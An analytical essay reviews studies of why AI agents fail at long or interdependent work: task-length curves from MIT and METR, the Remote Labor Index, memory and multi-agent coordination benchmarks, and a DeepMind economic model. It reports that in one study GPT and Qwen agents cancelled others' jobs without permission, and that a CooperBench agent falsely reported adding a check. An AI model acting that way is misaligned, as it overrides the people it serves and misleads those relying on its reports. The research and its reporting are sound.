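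The best argument for this view is that people are slow at many things that are easy for a machine. A lawyer may need days to read a stack of contracts that a language model can search in minutes. The time a person takes on a job includes reading, typing and looking things up as well as the difficult parts, and only the difficult parts should make an agent fail. In the accounts close, entering invoices and estimating the cost of goods that arrived without an invoice each take the bookkeeper an hour, but the estimate needs far more judgment.

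Short tasks can also be hard. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks that take people a median of about 112 seconds. People completed about 73% of the tasks, while the best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%. Those scores are now out of date, but they show that a system able to search a very long document could still fail at a two-minute task.

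### Testing 6,648 office tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research group MIT FutureTech, tested the view on a much wider range of work. It started from the 18,786 tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation, and narrowed them to the 11,768 on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time.

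GPT-5 then wrote six examples of each task, each about 150 words long. It also checked that a text reply could complete each example and that the example contained all the necessary information. In one five-minute example, a waiter has to write three bills by hand for a table of five, with a happy-hour discount and separate taxes on food and alcohol. In a week-long example, the task is to create a nine-month training programme for future supervisors at a manufacturing firm, on a budget of $150,000.

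The researchers collected replies from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Each model received one prompt and wrote one reply of at most 700 words, so the study tests language models rather than agents.

The researchers used Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to recruit workers who lived in the United States and had at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each worker confirmed that an example was realistic and typical of the task, rated five models' replies to it and estimated how long the task would take a person. The researchers did not tell the workers that AI had written the replies.

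Workers rated each reply from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A 1 meant starting from scratch, and scores of 4 to 6 meant the reply was useful after editing. Replies scoring 7 or higher needed no edits, with 7 for minimally sufficient work, 8 for average quality and 9 for superior quality. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, because workers had failed attention checks, given implausible times or rated everything alike. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings. The median task takes a person two and three-quarter hours.

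### A shallow decline

Mertens and colleagues fitted the same type of curve as METR, which they write as

ln(odds of success) = α + β × log₁₀(T)

T is human time in minutes, and β is the change in the logarithm of the odds of success when a task takes ten times as long. Success means a rating of at least 7. In the July version, β is −0.27, so a tenfold increase in task length multiplies the odds by 0.76. If the success rate starts at 60%, the odds fall from 1.5 to 1.15 and the success rate falls to 53%. This is the drop of six to seven percentage points that Murray reports in *How will AI automation hit*, an article from MIT's business school. If the hazard rate were constant, a model that succeeded on 60% of one-hour tasks would succeed on 0.6% of ten-hour tasks.

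A higher standard lowers the whole curve but barely changes its slope. The July coefficients for models with more than 100 billion parameters give these success rates:

| Standard | 1-hour task | 10-hour task | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient (7 or more) | 67% | 60% | about 200 hours |
| At least average (8 or more) | 57% | 50% | about 9 hours |
| Superior (9) | 32% | 27% | about 3 seconds |

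An employer who needs superior work would reject about two-thirds of the replies to one-hour tasks and nearly three-quarters of those to ten-hour tasks. The last column shows why a 50% horizon summarizes a flat curve poorly. A modest change in the standard moves the horizon from weeks of work to a few seconds, and both values lie outside the range of most of the data.

The first version of the study appeared in March 2026 and had less than a third as many ratings as the July version. Mertens and colleagues kept their conclusion in July, and the slope became slightly flatter.

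| | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Ratings | over 17,000 | 60,845 |
| Slope (β) | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Fall from 60% when a task is ten times longer | 7.6 points | 6.6 points |
| Leading models, mid-2024 to autumn 2025 | 50% to 65% on tasks of 3–4 hours | 60% to over 70% on tasks of 1.5 hours |
| Projected success on most text tasks | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

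The projections assume that models keep improving at the same pace, and the researchers regard them as an upper bound.

The average slope hides differences between occupations. In the March version, the decline was steepest in personal care and service, at −0.93, followed by architecture and engineering at −0.45. In about three-quarters of the groups, the researchers could not distinguish the slope from zero. Some of these groups had too few ratings to show much. Legal work, for example, had a slope of −0.04 from only 250 ratings, so the true slope could be −0.6. The result for office and administrative support is more informative because 1,865 ratings gave a slope of −0.17, plus or minus about 0.2.

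### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens and colleagues use their slope to distinguish two ways AI could improve. In a "crashing wave", success falls steeply with task length, so a slightly better model becomes likely to succeed on tasks in a narrow range of lengths where the previous model was likely to fail. In a "rising tide", success falls only slightly with task length, and a better model does somewhat better on tasks of every length. They assign METR's results to the first pattern and their own to the second.

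Their own comparison of older and newer models fits the second pattern well. Models released from 2025 onwards did better than earlier ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks. The effect of model size was less even, with larger models in the July regression leading smaller ones by nine percentage points on one-hour tasks but only five on 100-hour tasks.

METR's curves are steeper. Mertens and colleagues put METR's slope at −1.08, at which a 60% success rate would fall to 34% on tasks ten times as long. The difference may be even greater for single models, since the two horizons METR published for Claude 3.7 Sonnet imply a slope of about −2.3.

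Abrupt change is harder to find in METR's work. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* describes METR's evidence as models going from "almost never to almost always in just a few years". By METR's formula, with the slope of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon has to grow 81-fold for the success rate on a given task to go from 10% to 90%. That is a little over six doublings, which would take about two years if the horizon doubles every four months and nearly four years if it doubles every seven. "A few years" is therefore accurate, but a worker who watched success rates rise over that time would hardly be surprised. On MIT's July figures, the same change would take more than ten years.

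METR also describes a gradual change. According to an online summary by AI Engineer, a conference for software developers, METR's Joel Becker said in a talk that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completes nearly all tasks of up to about four minutes, struggles with the longest, and has partial success in between. Most jobs contain tasks of many lengths, and agents would begin to succeed at them at different times, so even METR's steeper curves would usually mean gradual change for a whole occupation. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that "crashing wave" is their own characterisation.

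METR also did not claim that its curves apply to all work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes the narrow range of tasks as an important limitation of the original study. On its public tracker, METR warns that its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that it expects horizons to vary greatly between fields. A flatter curve for other office work is compatible with these statements. Mertens and colleagues represent METR's view of the slope fairly, but they overstate how sudden and how general METR considers the change to be.

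Comparing the two groups' doubling times can be misleading. Mertens and colleagues reported in March that the task length their leading models could handle doubled every 3.8 months, compared with METR's long-run figure of about seven months. But when the curve is flat, even a small rise in the success rate lengthens the horizon considerably. In the July data, the odds of success rise by about half each year. At that rate, the horizon would double in less than three months with MIT's slope, but in about 20 months with the slope of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Mertens and colleagues recognise the problem and prefer to measure progress by success rates.

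### Why do the slopes differ?

MIT's own results suggest that its findings don't differ from METR's simply because METR tested software work and MIT tested everything else. In the March breakdown, computer and mathematical occupations had a slope of −0.25, slightly flatter than the average. If software work were enough to produce a steep decline, these occupations should have shown one. The comparison is imperfect because O*NET's tasks for them include training colleagues and writing documents, but the format of the test may matter more than the field.

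Mertens and colleagues considered several other explanations. METR's collection includes tasks of a few seconds that models almost never fail, but removing the shortest ones only changed the slope from −1.08 to −0.99. Workers' guesses about task length could also be inaccurate enough to obscure a real decline. In a simulation that started from METR's slope, the median guess had to be off by a factor of 5.5 to flatten the slope to −0.27, which the researchers consider implausible. However, the simulation covers only random errors, so it doesn't capture the flattening that would occur if workers systematically overestimated the length of easy tasks that sound long.

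The explanation they find more promising is that METR's tasks have definite answers, such as finding a bug, while many office tasks can be done acceptably in several ways. They also offer a formal interpretation that links their result to the theory of accumulating errors. Suppose a task that takes a person time T contains

N = N₀ × T^γ

critical steps that depend on one another, and that a model fails if it makes a fatal mistake before the last of them. If γ = 1, the number of such steps grows in proportion to human time. If γ is close to zero, longer tasks have hardly any more of them. Provided that the number of steps a model can survive follows a suitable (log-logistic) distribution with spread σ, the slope of the success curve is −γ/σ.

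On this interpretation, a flat slope means that longer office tasks mostly have more independent parts, rather than longer chains of dependent steps. The supervisors' training programme needs selection criteria, a timetable, a budget and a plan for measuring results, and a weak paragraph on measurement does little harm to the timetable. In the accounts close, by contrast, a duplicated invoice makes the profit figure wrong. Errors could therefore accumulate across dependent steps even though the time a task takes a person predicts failure badly. The researchers stress that their regression does not depend on this interpretation, and nobody counted the dependent steps in the 6,648 tasks.

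### Length in the Remote Labor Index

Most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index require several files that fit together, which makes them more complex than tasks that need a single text reply. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how many hours they had taken professionals and calculated the pass rates of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 in each group. The rates were flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. The Center concluded that METR's time-horizon approach fits this collection poorly, and it continues to report the automation rate instead.

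This view holds that the kind of work matters more than the hours it takes. Transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game are quick jobs for a skilled professional, but agents could not do them. Agents took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours.

The flat result is a little more impressive because the budget was fixed, which should hurt long projects more than short ones. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had a default budget of $50 for each project, whether the professional had needed three hours or a hundred. But the Center set the budget high enough that agents seldom ran out, and a second agent criticised each draft, which gave them a chance to fix mistakes.

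This evidence is limited by the low scores. GPT-5.5 passed 15 of the 240 projects and Opus 4.8 passed 20. If the projects are divided by length into four equal groups, Opus 4.8 averages five passes per group, and chance alone could easily produce two in one group and eight in another. With MIT's slope, a pass rate of 8.3% would fall to 6.5% on projects ten times as long, a difference far too small to detect here. With METR's slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would fall below 1%, which would be easier to detect, especially with three models. The flat lines are therefore some evidence against a steep decline but almost none against a mild one.

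The Center thinks the pattern may change as models improve. Fable 5.2's rate of 41.3% in November means about 99 successful projects, enough for a much better test of whether length matters.

### What a 700-word reply leaves out

MIT's scores were well above the minimum, but its tasks required much simpler output. Someone who spent a week on the supervisors' training programme would probably interview managers, negotiate with the union and revise the budget after each conversation. The model only had to describe the result in 700 words. It didn't have to keep files consistent or notice a colleague's changes. If these activities are what make long assignments difficult, the study showed that length made little difference only for tasks that left out the difficulty.

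The study's defenders can point out that workers confirmed each example as realistic and typical before rating the replies. The word limit should also have counted against the models on long tasks, because a worker who expected a full week's output could have marked 700 words as insufficient. But a request can be typical even if a short reply would not finish the job. Mertens himself warns, in Murray's article, that the success rates do not show what share of tasks companies can or should automate. In practice, the information the researchers supplied in each prompt may be incomplete or hard to bring together.

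The workers' judgment may also explain the flat curve. Workers could check the waiter's bills with a calculator, and one did catch a reply that charged both halves of a shared starter at the full discounted price. Faults in a leadership programme that nobody has tried are harder to identify. Another example task is to write a hotel's weekend staff schedule, and one well-rated reply lists 35 shift entries. To check it properly, a worker would have to add up the hours and the rest periods between shifts. If workers missed more mistakes in replies to longer tasks, the ratings would not show a real decline.

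*Rising Tides*, a blog post about the March version, suggests that tired or charitable workers may have been lenient on long tasks. The post was written with AI assistance and offers no measurements, but the concern is reasonable. Mertens and colleagues can partly answer it. The slope was almost the same for workers who passed every attention check (−0.267) as for those who failed one (−0.272). It was flatter when the replies were shown in random order (−0.24) than in a fixed order (−0.36), so the better procedure strengthened their result. These checks address carelessness and the order of presentation, but not whether conscientious workers miss more errors in long tasks. To test that, the researchers would have to plant known mistakes in the replies and count how many the workers found.

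### Declines hidden by a mixture of work

Success rates can also fall steeply with task length in every kind of work yet stay flat for all work together, if the longer tasks tend to be of an easier kind. In the invented example below, an agent attempts 200 projects of two kinds.

| | 5-hour projects | 40-hour projects |
|---|---|---|
| Report writing | 16 of 20 succeed (80%) | 40 of 80 succeed (50%) |
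| 3D modelling | 24 of 80 succeed (30%) | 2 of 20 succeed (10%) |
| All projects | 40 of 100 succeed (40%) | 42 of 100 succeed (42%) |

The agent does much worse on long projects of both kinds, yet its overall success rate rises slightly because most of the long projects are reports. If each column had equal numbers of reports and 3D models, the rate would have dropped from 55% to 30%. A client choosing between a five-hour and a 40-hour modelling job needs the figures in the second row, because the bottom row would misleadingly suggest that length makes no difference.

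The Center for AI Safety's explanation of its result is consistent with success rates falling as projects get longer within each kind of work. If quick jobs such as music transcription are especially hard for agents, and long ones such as digital art are easier, combining them could hide that decline. The Center did not publish pass rates by length for each kind of project, and such rates would hardly have been reliable, since even Fable 5, the best of the three models, had fewer than 40 successes. The lower success rates of OpenAI's coding agents on the company's longer research tasks suggest that length can matter within a single field.

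In the MIT study, Mertens and colleagues compared only tasks within the same occupation and adjusted for workers' age, education and similar characteristics. The slope flattened from −0.24 to −0.17, so a mixture of easy and hard occupations was not hiding a steeper decline. A mixture of tasks within an occupation could still hide one, because the same accountant both answers routine letters and reconciles ledgers. Testing this would require grouping tasks by how their parts depend on one another, which O*NET's job titles do not show.

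## The view that dependence and shared information are the main obstacle

Some researchers think agents fail mainly where the parts of an assignment have to fit together, and that a long assignment is hard only if it has many such places. For example, a training programme for supervisors can still be useful with one weak paragraph, but a single duplicated invoice makes a month's profit figure wrong.

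The month-end accounts close shows how this differs from errors that accumulate with every step. Its eight subtasks have ten links, where one subtask needs another's result. Suppose an agent gets each subtask right 99% of the time given correct inputs, but carries a result correctly across a link only 95% of the time. It would complete the close correctly in 55% of months (0.99^8 × 0.95^10). Eight unrelated one-hour jobs would take a person just as long, but the agent would get all eight right 92% of the time. Even if it did every subtask of the close perfectly, its success rate would rise only from 55% to 60%.

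In its 2025 paper on long tasks, METR rated tasks for "messiness", using 16 features of real work such as whether mistakes can be undone and whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than length alone would predict, although their success on messy and tidy tasks improved at a similar pace. This suggests that something besides length affects performance, but the ratings don't show what it is, and few of the features concern links between a task's parts.

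### Carrying information from one session to the next

Even an agent working alone has to keep its work consistent with what it did earlier. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with MemoryArena, a benchmark of 701 tasks with about seven subtasks each. Every subtask is a separate session, and the agent knows about earlier sessions only through its memory system. In a shopping task, it might buy a television in one session and a stand in a later one, so it has to recall the screen size. In a travel task, one traveller has a finished itinerary and five to eight others join one at a time. One of them might want a hotel rated at least two levels above an earlier traveller's.

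The simplest memory system adds the full record of earlier sessions to the start of each new one. Other systems condense the record into notes, or store it and search it for relevant passages (retrieval). The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-5 mini completed with each type of system.

| Kind of task | Full record | Condensed notes (average of five systems) | Retrieval (average of four systems) |
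|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Group travel | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Web search | 6% | 15% | 19% |
| Mathematics | 21% | 16% | 23% |
| Physics | 50% | 33% | 48% |

Stronger models also had trouble completing tasks when they could do most of the individual steps. With the full record, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 79% of the purchases correctly but completed only 12% of the six-item bundles. If each purchase had an independent 79% chance of success, it would have completed 24%. A shortfall like this would arise if later purchases were harder than earlier ones.

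He and colleagues measured success at each position in the sequence and found such a pattern. Success fell as the sequence went on for every memory system, and none held steady across all kinds of task. In web search, where a single subtask can produce a record of more than 120,000 tokens (short pieces of text), agents with the full record declined fastest. Retrieval and condensed notes slowed the decline. In mathematics and travel planning, retrieval held up better than condensed notes, probably because those tasks require the exact wording of an earlier result or the exact time of a booking.

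These results support the view that handling information is a large part of the difficulty, since changing only the memory system changed how fast success declined. The decline itself is weaker evidence, because later subtasks both follow more work and depend on more of it, and MemoryArena has no matching set of unrelated subtasks to separate the two effects. He and colleagues suggest that small errors in the agent's picture of the task accumulate from session to session, which is close to the theory of accumulating errors. The zeros for group travel are even weaker evidence about dependence. Each itinerary has 30 slots to fill, and GPT-5 mini met only about half of the travellers' constraints, so it would have failed even if the slots were unrelated.

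CEO-Bench extends the problem over 500 simulated days. The effects of a decision appear only after a delay, and some of the variables behind them are hidden. A simple fixed rule did better than most of the models. This suggests the models gained little from being able to adjust their decisions, but it doesn't show whether they forgot what they had done or misjudged what they couldn't see.

The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index give mixed evidence for this view. In the first round, evaluators found poor quality about three times as often as inconsistencies between files. In November 2026, agents succeeded far more often than in the first round, but projects with many files that have to fit together were still the hardest. Dependence may become the main obstacle only when agents can do the individual parts well.

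### Two agents on the same code

If links between parts cause failures, dividing a job between two agents should make it harder, because the agents have to share information that a single agent would already have. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 652 software tasks based on 12 open-source code libraries. In each task, two agents each add a different feature to the same code. Each agent works on its own copy and can message the other at any time. The test software then merges the two sets of changes and checks whether both features work. The researchers wrote a joint solution for each task to confirm that the features were compatible, but in 77.3% of the tasks the separate solutions would conflict.

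Working in pairs, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent building both features. The total work was the same and each agent in a pair had less of it, so the length of the job can't explain the difference. CooperBench is therefore better evidence for the view than any decline over a sequence of subtasks.

The gap between a single agent and a pair was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents have effort to spare for coordination on easy tasks, and that this spare effort disappears as the coding gets harder. On the hardest tasks, even a single agent rarely succeeds, so a pair can't do much worse.

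Larger teams did worse still. In a small experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These tasks must have been unusually easy for pairs, whose overall success rate was much lower. If each additional agent brought another feature, as in the basic design, the extra work could explain part of the fall, but probably not all of it. If agents succeeded independently, each at the rate implied by the result for pairs, teams of three would succeed 57% of the time and teams of four 47%. The actual fall was steeper, perhaps because a team of four contains six pairs that can conflict instead of one.

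Agents that could message each other made fewer conflicting edits than agents that couldn't, but they didn't complete a significantly larger share of tasks. They spent up to 20% of their steps on communication. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs had conflicting edits, compared with 51.5% otherwise. The plans mostly settled who would edit which lines, so two agents could still write code that didn't work together because they had never discussed what values it should use.

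Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why they failed. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained its plan and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, and in the other 26% communication failed, for example because nobody answered a question. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported doing so, but the check was missing from the merged code. The other agent could not have known, because it had no access to its partner's copy.

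The models date from 2025. Newer ones may coordinate better, but the same problem has appeared in newer models in research where the agents represent different people.

### One agent for everyone or one for each person

Colleagues' personal AI agents may soon compete for the same meeting room or budget. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, compared a single agent that serves everyone, called the coordinator, with separate agents for each person that can message one another. The researchers chose requests that current models can handle individually, so that any difference would reflect coordination.

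They built 77 scenarios in four settings. In the first, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers need their fixes tested and merged before a software release, but there is too little testing time. In the third, assistants arrange a group meal or trip for which one person has made a particular request. In the fourth, receptionists find urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic.

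| Setting and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the optimum | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: value merged, as a share of the best plan | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Group bookings: request honoured | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

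Under the computing budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of agents that tried at least once to change a job fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16 for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Teams that started late, or used tokens on jobs they never finished, also scored lower. Teams whose agents couldn't send messages did worst, reaching 7% of the optimum with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

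Coordination between agents accounts for about half of Opus 5's shortfall in teams and less than a quarter of Sonnet 5's. Opus 5 fell 36 percentage points short of the optimum even when it served everyone as the coordinator, and a further 34 points short in teams. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 68 and 20 points. The shortfall that remains with a coordinator may still involve dependence, since the coordinator also has to divide one budget among many jobs.

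More cooperative behaviour did not always help the group. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, presumably because the agents had cut less valuable jobs, though the researchers who owned those jobs would probably have objected.

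The group bookings show that sending an agent information doesn't ensure that the agent will use it. In one scenario, four colleagues order dinner on a $92 budget. Darius, who has coeliac disease, has left a note asking for two plain gluten-free side dishes so that the others can eat properly, and an order that respects this costs $91.90. Across all the scenarios, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order in 94–99% of completed team runs. But an agent received messages only after finishing its current turn, so it had seen the request before ordering in only 47–67% of runs. When it had, it honoured the request 56–68% of the time, compared with 19–36% when it hadn't.

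### Scattered facts in a clinic

Paliskara and colleagues varied how information arrived in the clinic without changing the work. Dennis Ashfold takes the blood thinner warfarin and has just started an antibiotic that interacts with it, so he needs a blood test the same day. In the "assembled" version, he explains all this in one call. In the "scattered" version, he only asks to move next week's test, and over an hour later his daughter mentions the antibiotic to another agent when she calls about her inhaler. Somebody has to connect the two calls, find a routine appointment to move, and rebook the patient who loses it.

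| Model | Scattered: coordinator | Scattered: team | Assembled: coordinator | Assembled: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6% | 56.9% | 96.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.2% | 44.9% | 89.9% | 89.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% | 88.7% | 85.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% | 83.3% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 76.3% | 67.9% | 92.1% | 82.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's team was 36 points behind its coordinator when the facts were scattered and four points behind when they were assembled. The patients, calendar and deadlines were the same in both cases, so this is the clearest evidence in the study that shared information is the obstacle. Terra and Sonnet 5 show the same pattern. Sonnet 5's coordinator also lost 29 points when the facts were scattered, even though it took every call itself, so connecting facts that arrive separately can be hard for a single agent too.

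Opus 5 and Qwen3.8 Max don't fit the pattern, since their teams trailed by about the same amount in both versions. Opus 5's agents tended to book urgent patients on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. For 80% of the patients they missed in the scattered version, an agent had every relevant fact by the end of the morning. In 57% of cases, the agent that last dealt with the patient had them all but didn't make the booking.

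Messaging could even hurt performance. In runs of the same scenarios, teams without messaging did as well as or better than teams with it for every model except Terra. Opus 5's teams scored 81.0% without messaging and 69.5% with it, while Qwen's scored 80.9% and 76.5%. Agents without messaging could still see the shared calendar and write notes on patients' records. Sending a message also ended an agent's turn, which may have delayed bookings. Terra may have been the exception because its agents without messaging often stopped replying, and the test software then retired them for the rest of the run.

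The clinic scenarios somewhat favour the coordinator, because the researchers kept only those in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could reach 80% success. That would have excluded any scenarios that suited a team better than a single agent. This selection doesn't explain why scattering the facts widened the gap so much for three models.

### Instructions that closed the gap

Many of these failures disappeared when the researchers told the agents what to do. In the clinic, the best instructions were to book urgent patients the same day, act on information about a patient even if it came from a relative, and make the booking before anything else. In the software release, an additional agent led the team, everyone knew which fixes mattered most, and the lead dropped the least important one at the start. For group bookings, the researchers gave the agents house rules against changing other people's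 items or ordering too early.

| Setting | Model | Team before | Team after | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Opus 5 | 70.5% | 95.3% | 84.3% |
| Clinic | Sonnet 5 | 65.3% | 91.8% | 74.2% |
| Software release | Opus 5 | 81% | 97% | 92% |
| Software release | Sonnet 5 | 78% | 97% | 93% |
| Group bookings | Opus 5 | 44% | 58% | 88% |
| Group bookings | Sonnet 5 | 37% | 61% | 75% |

With the computing budget, having a team lead rank jobs by value helped Claude teams outperform the coordinator when there were four or eight users, but not when there were 16.

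The instructed teams had an unfair advantage because the coordinator didn't receive the same help. In the clinic, the coordinator wasn't given the rule about same-day bookings, although Opus 5 might well have been as good at following it when working alone. In the computing scenarios, the team lead was told to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was asked to do its best for everyone. The results show that instructions can greatly improve a team's performance, but not that an instructed team is better than an instructed coordinator.

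Adding a lead who didn't know the priorities could lower a team's score. In the hardest release scenario, it cut the Opus 5 team's score from 65% to 38% and the Sonnet 5 team's from 55% to 44%. The agents needed to know what mattered most, and this lead added a participant without adding that information.

For group bookings, a software check worked better than giving one agent sole control of the order. When the researchers repeated failed team runs without changes, Opus 5 honoured the request in 45.5% of them and Sonnet 5 in 30.3%. When the software blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, the rates rose to 73.1% and 62.3%. Letting only a designated lead place the order made almost no difference for either model.

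These remedies suggest that poor coordination doesn't set a fixed limit on what agents can do. Often the model could already do the right thing but needed a rule or a well-timed message. However, Paliskara and colleagues designed the remedies after studying the failures and tested them in the same scenarios. A company wouldn't know in advance which rule its agents were missing, and a rule written for the clinic wouldn't help with a dinner order. In CooperBench, better prompts produced only marginal improvements.

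### Competence and coordination in an economic model

Better coordination could matter far more to the economy than its effect on any single assignment. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, separate two kinds of ability. Competence is how well an agent does the work itself, and coordination is how well its productivity holds up as the organisation grows. In their worked example, a firm with m workers produces

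output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

L is the firm's competence and c its workers' average coordination. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last factor is the loss from having to keep track of more colleagues, after allowing for what workers gain from each other's output. While c is below 1, output per worker is highest at

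best size = 1.75/(1−c) − 1

| Coordination (c) | Best size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 workers |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 workers |
| 0.99 | 174 workers |
| 1 or more | no limit |

L doesn't appear in the second formula. An AI system that became twice as competent would double the output of every firm made up of its copies, but the best size for such a firm would stay the same. In the example, with coordination at the average human level, that size is about seven copies.

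A firm's competence depends on its mix of skills. A coder with a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing has a competence of only 1.8, because competence (L) is the harmonic mean of the two skills, which gives most weight to the weaker one. A writer with the opposite skills also scores 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of both averages 5 in each skill, so its competence is 5, and in a team of six each person produces 13.8 units instead of 5.0. Copies of one AI model all have the same weak points, so human teams can outperform AI agents that are more competent than the average person.

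The threshold for the AI's coordination is c = 1. Below it, a growing market gains more firms of limited size, and each firm's share shrinks towards zero. Above it, larger firms are always more productive, and in a large enough market nearly all output comes from firms about as big as the market itself. Imas and colleagues suggest that poor coordination could help explain why rapid progress in AI has changed the economy so little. They cite multi-agent tests, including a Google study of agent teams, as evidence that current systems are still below the threshold.

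The model rests on strong assumptions. Firms can make unlimited copies of an AI agent at a constant cost per copy, while the number of people is fixed. New firms can enter freely, and competition removes their profits. A firm's coordination is the average of its members' coordination, as if each agent contributed a fixed amount. Imas and colleagues stress that their results follow from these assumptions and are not forecasts.

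The model shows why coordination would matter if it limited agents, but not that it does limit them. The idea that each agent has a fixed level of coordination also fits poorly with *Worse Together*, where the same AI model went from 70.5% to 95.3% in the clinic after receiving new instructions. At least some of c seems to depend on the rules and software around the agents. If so, a company might be able to raise c without waiting for a better AI model.

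### Human teams and simulated colleagues

The two team studies can't show whether agents coordinate worse than people do, because they compare several agents with one agent that does all the work, not with human teams doing the same tasks. Khatua and colleagues contrast their result with human teams, which they say usually benefit from additional members. But two human programmers who had to work on separate copies and communicate only by text might also produce code that didn't fit together. In the economic model, human teams also become less productive once they grow beyond a certain size.

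A single coordinator is also not always available. It would have to see everyone's requests and private notes, which rival companies would be unlikely to accept and colleagues might not like. Without one, the useful comparison is with the people who would otherwise do the work, such as four colleagues ordering their own dinner or a team of receptionists sharing one calendar. A team of agents could do much worse than a coordinator and still do better than those people.

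The people in these tests are simulated, which may make coordination look harder than it is. In the scattered version of the clinic, an agent can call Dennis Ashfold back to ask about his medicines. He says the dentist gave him some tablets and he would have to fetch the box to read the name, then hangs up. A human receptionist would ask him to go and get the box, but further calls about his medicines produce the same scripted reply.

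## The view that better division of the work removes the limits

In the clinic scenarios of *Worse Together*, a few lines of instruction raised the score of a team of Claude Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3% without any change to the model. People who blame the set-up for agents' failures regard this as typical. They think agents fail at long assignments because they are given the whole assignment at once, with poor tools and no intermediate checks. In their view, agents could handle assignments of almost any length if a competent person divided the work into pieces and had each piece checked before anyone built on it.

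The most extreme example is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) describes an experiment by Meyerson and colleagues in which AI models completed a million-step run without an error. An agent with 99.99% success per step would have practically no chance of doing this alone. Meyerson and colleagues split the run into single steps, showed the models only what each step needed and settled every move by a vote. But the puzzle has a fixed procedure, and the position of the discs contains all the information needed for the next move. In an accounts close, by contrast, the right treatment of an invoice may depend on a conversation with the supplier two weeks earlier.

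### Better working conditions in the Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety improved the agents' setup before its July 2026 round of freelance projects. Each agent had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D work and Kdenlive for video, which it could operate by taking screenshots, clicking and typing. It had up to 24 hours for each project and a powerful graphics processor for rendering. A second agent, the critic, opened the finished files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until the critic had no more objections or the budget ran out.

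The Center added the critic because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. Many faults from the first round, such as missing parts and unusable files, look like ones a critic could catch. The Center reports that the loop improved results, but gives no figures comparing results with and without it.

The effects of the new conditions and the new models can't be separated using the published scores. The previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 4.2% with different software, and the Center did not report a score for it under the new conditions. If the conditions explained all of the difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, they would have doubled the automation rate from 4.2% to 8.3%. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% with the same kind of set-up, so even on that assumption the choice of model mattered about as much. Fable 5 did have a budget of $150 per project instead of $50,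 but mainly because its tokens cost more.

The critic probably shares the weakness of the Center's automated judge, because both are agents that have to open professional files and notice what is wrong with them. GPT-5.5 delivered its crude 3D model of a bathroom under these conditions, so either the critic missed the problem or the budget ran out before the worker fixed it. A critic that finds only the obvious faults can still be useful, but its approval doesn't mean a client would accept the work.

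### How one engineer divided a year's work

The best case for this view is the rewrite of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused Bun's crashes. The Zig version had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments, in 1,448 files. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He did it in 11 days in May 2026 with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

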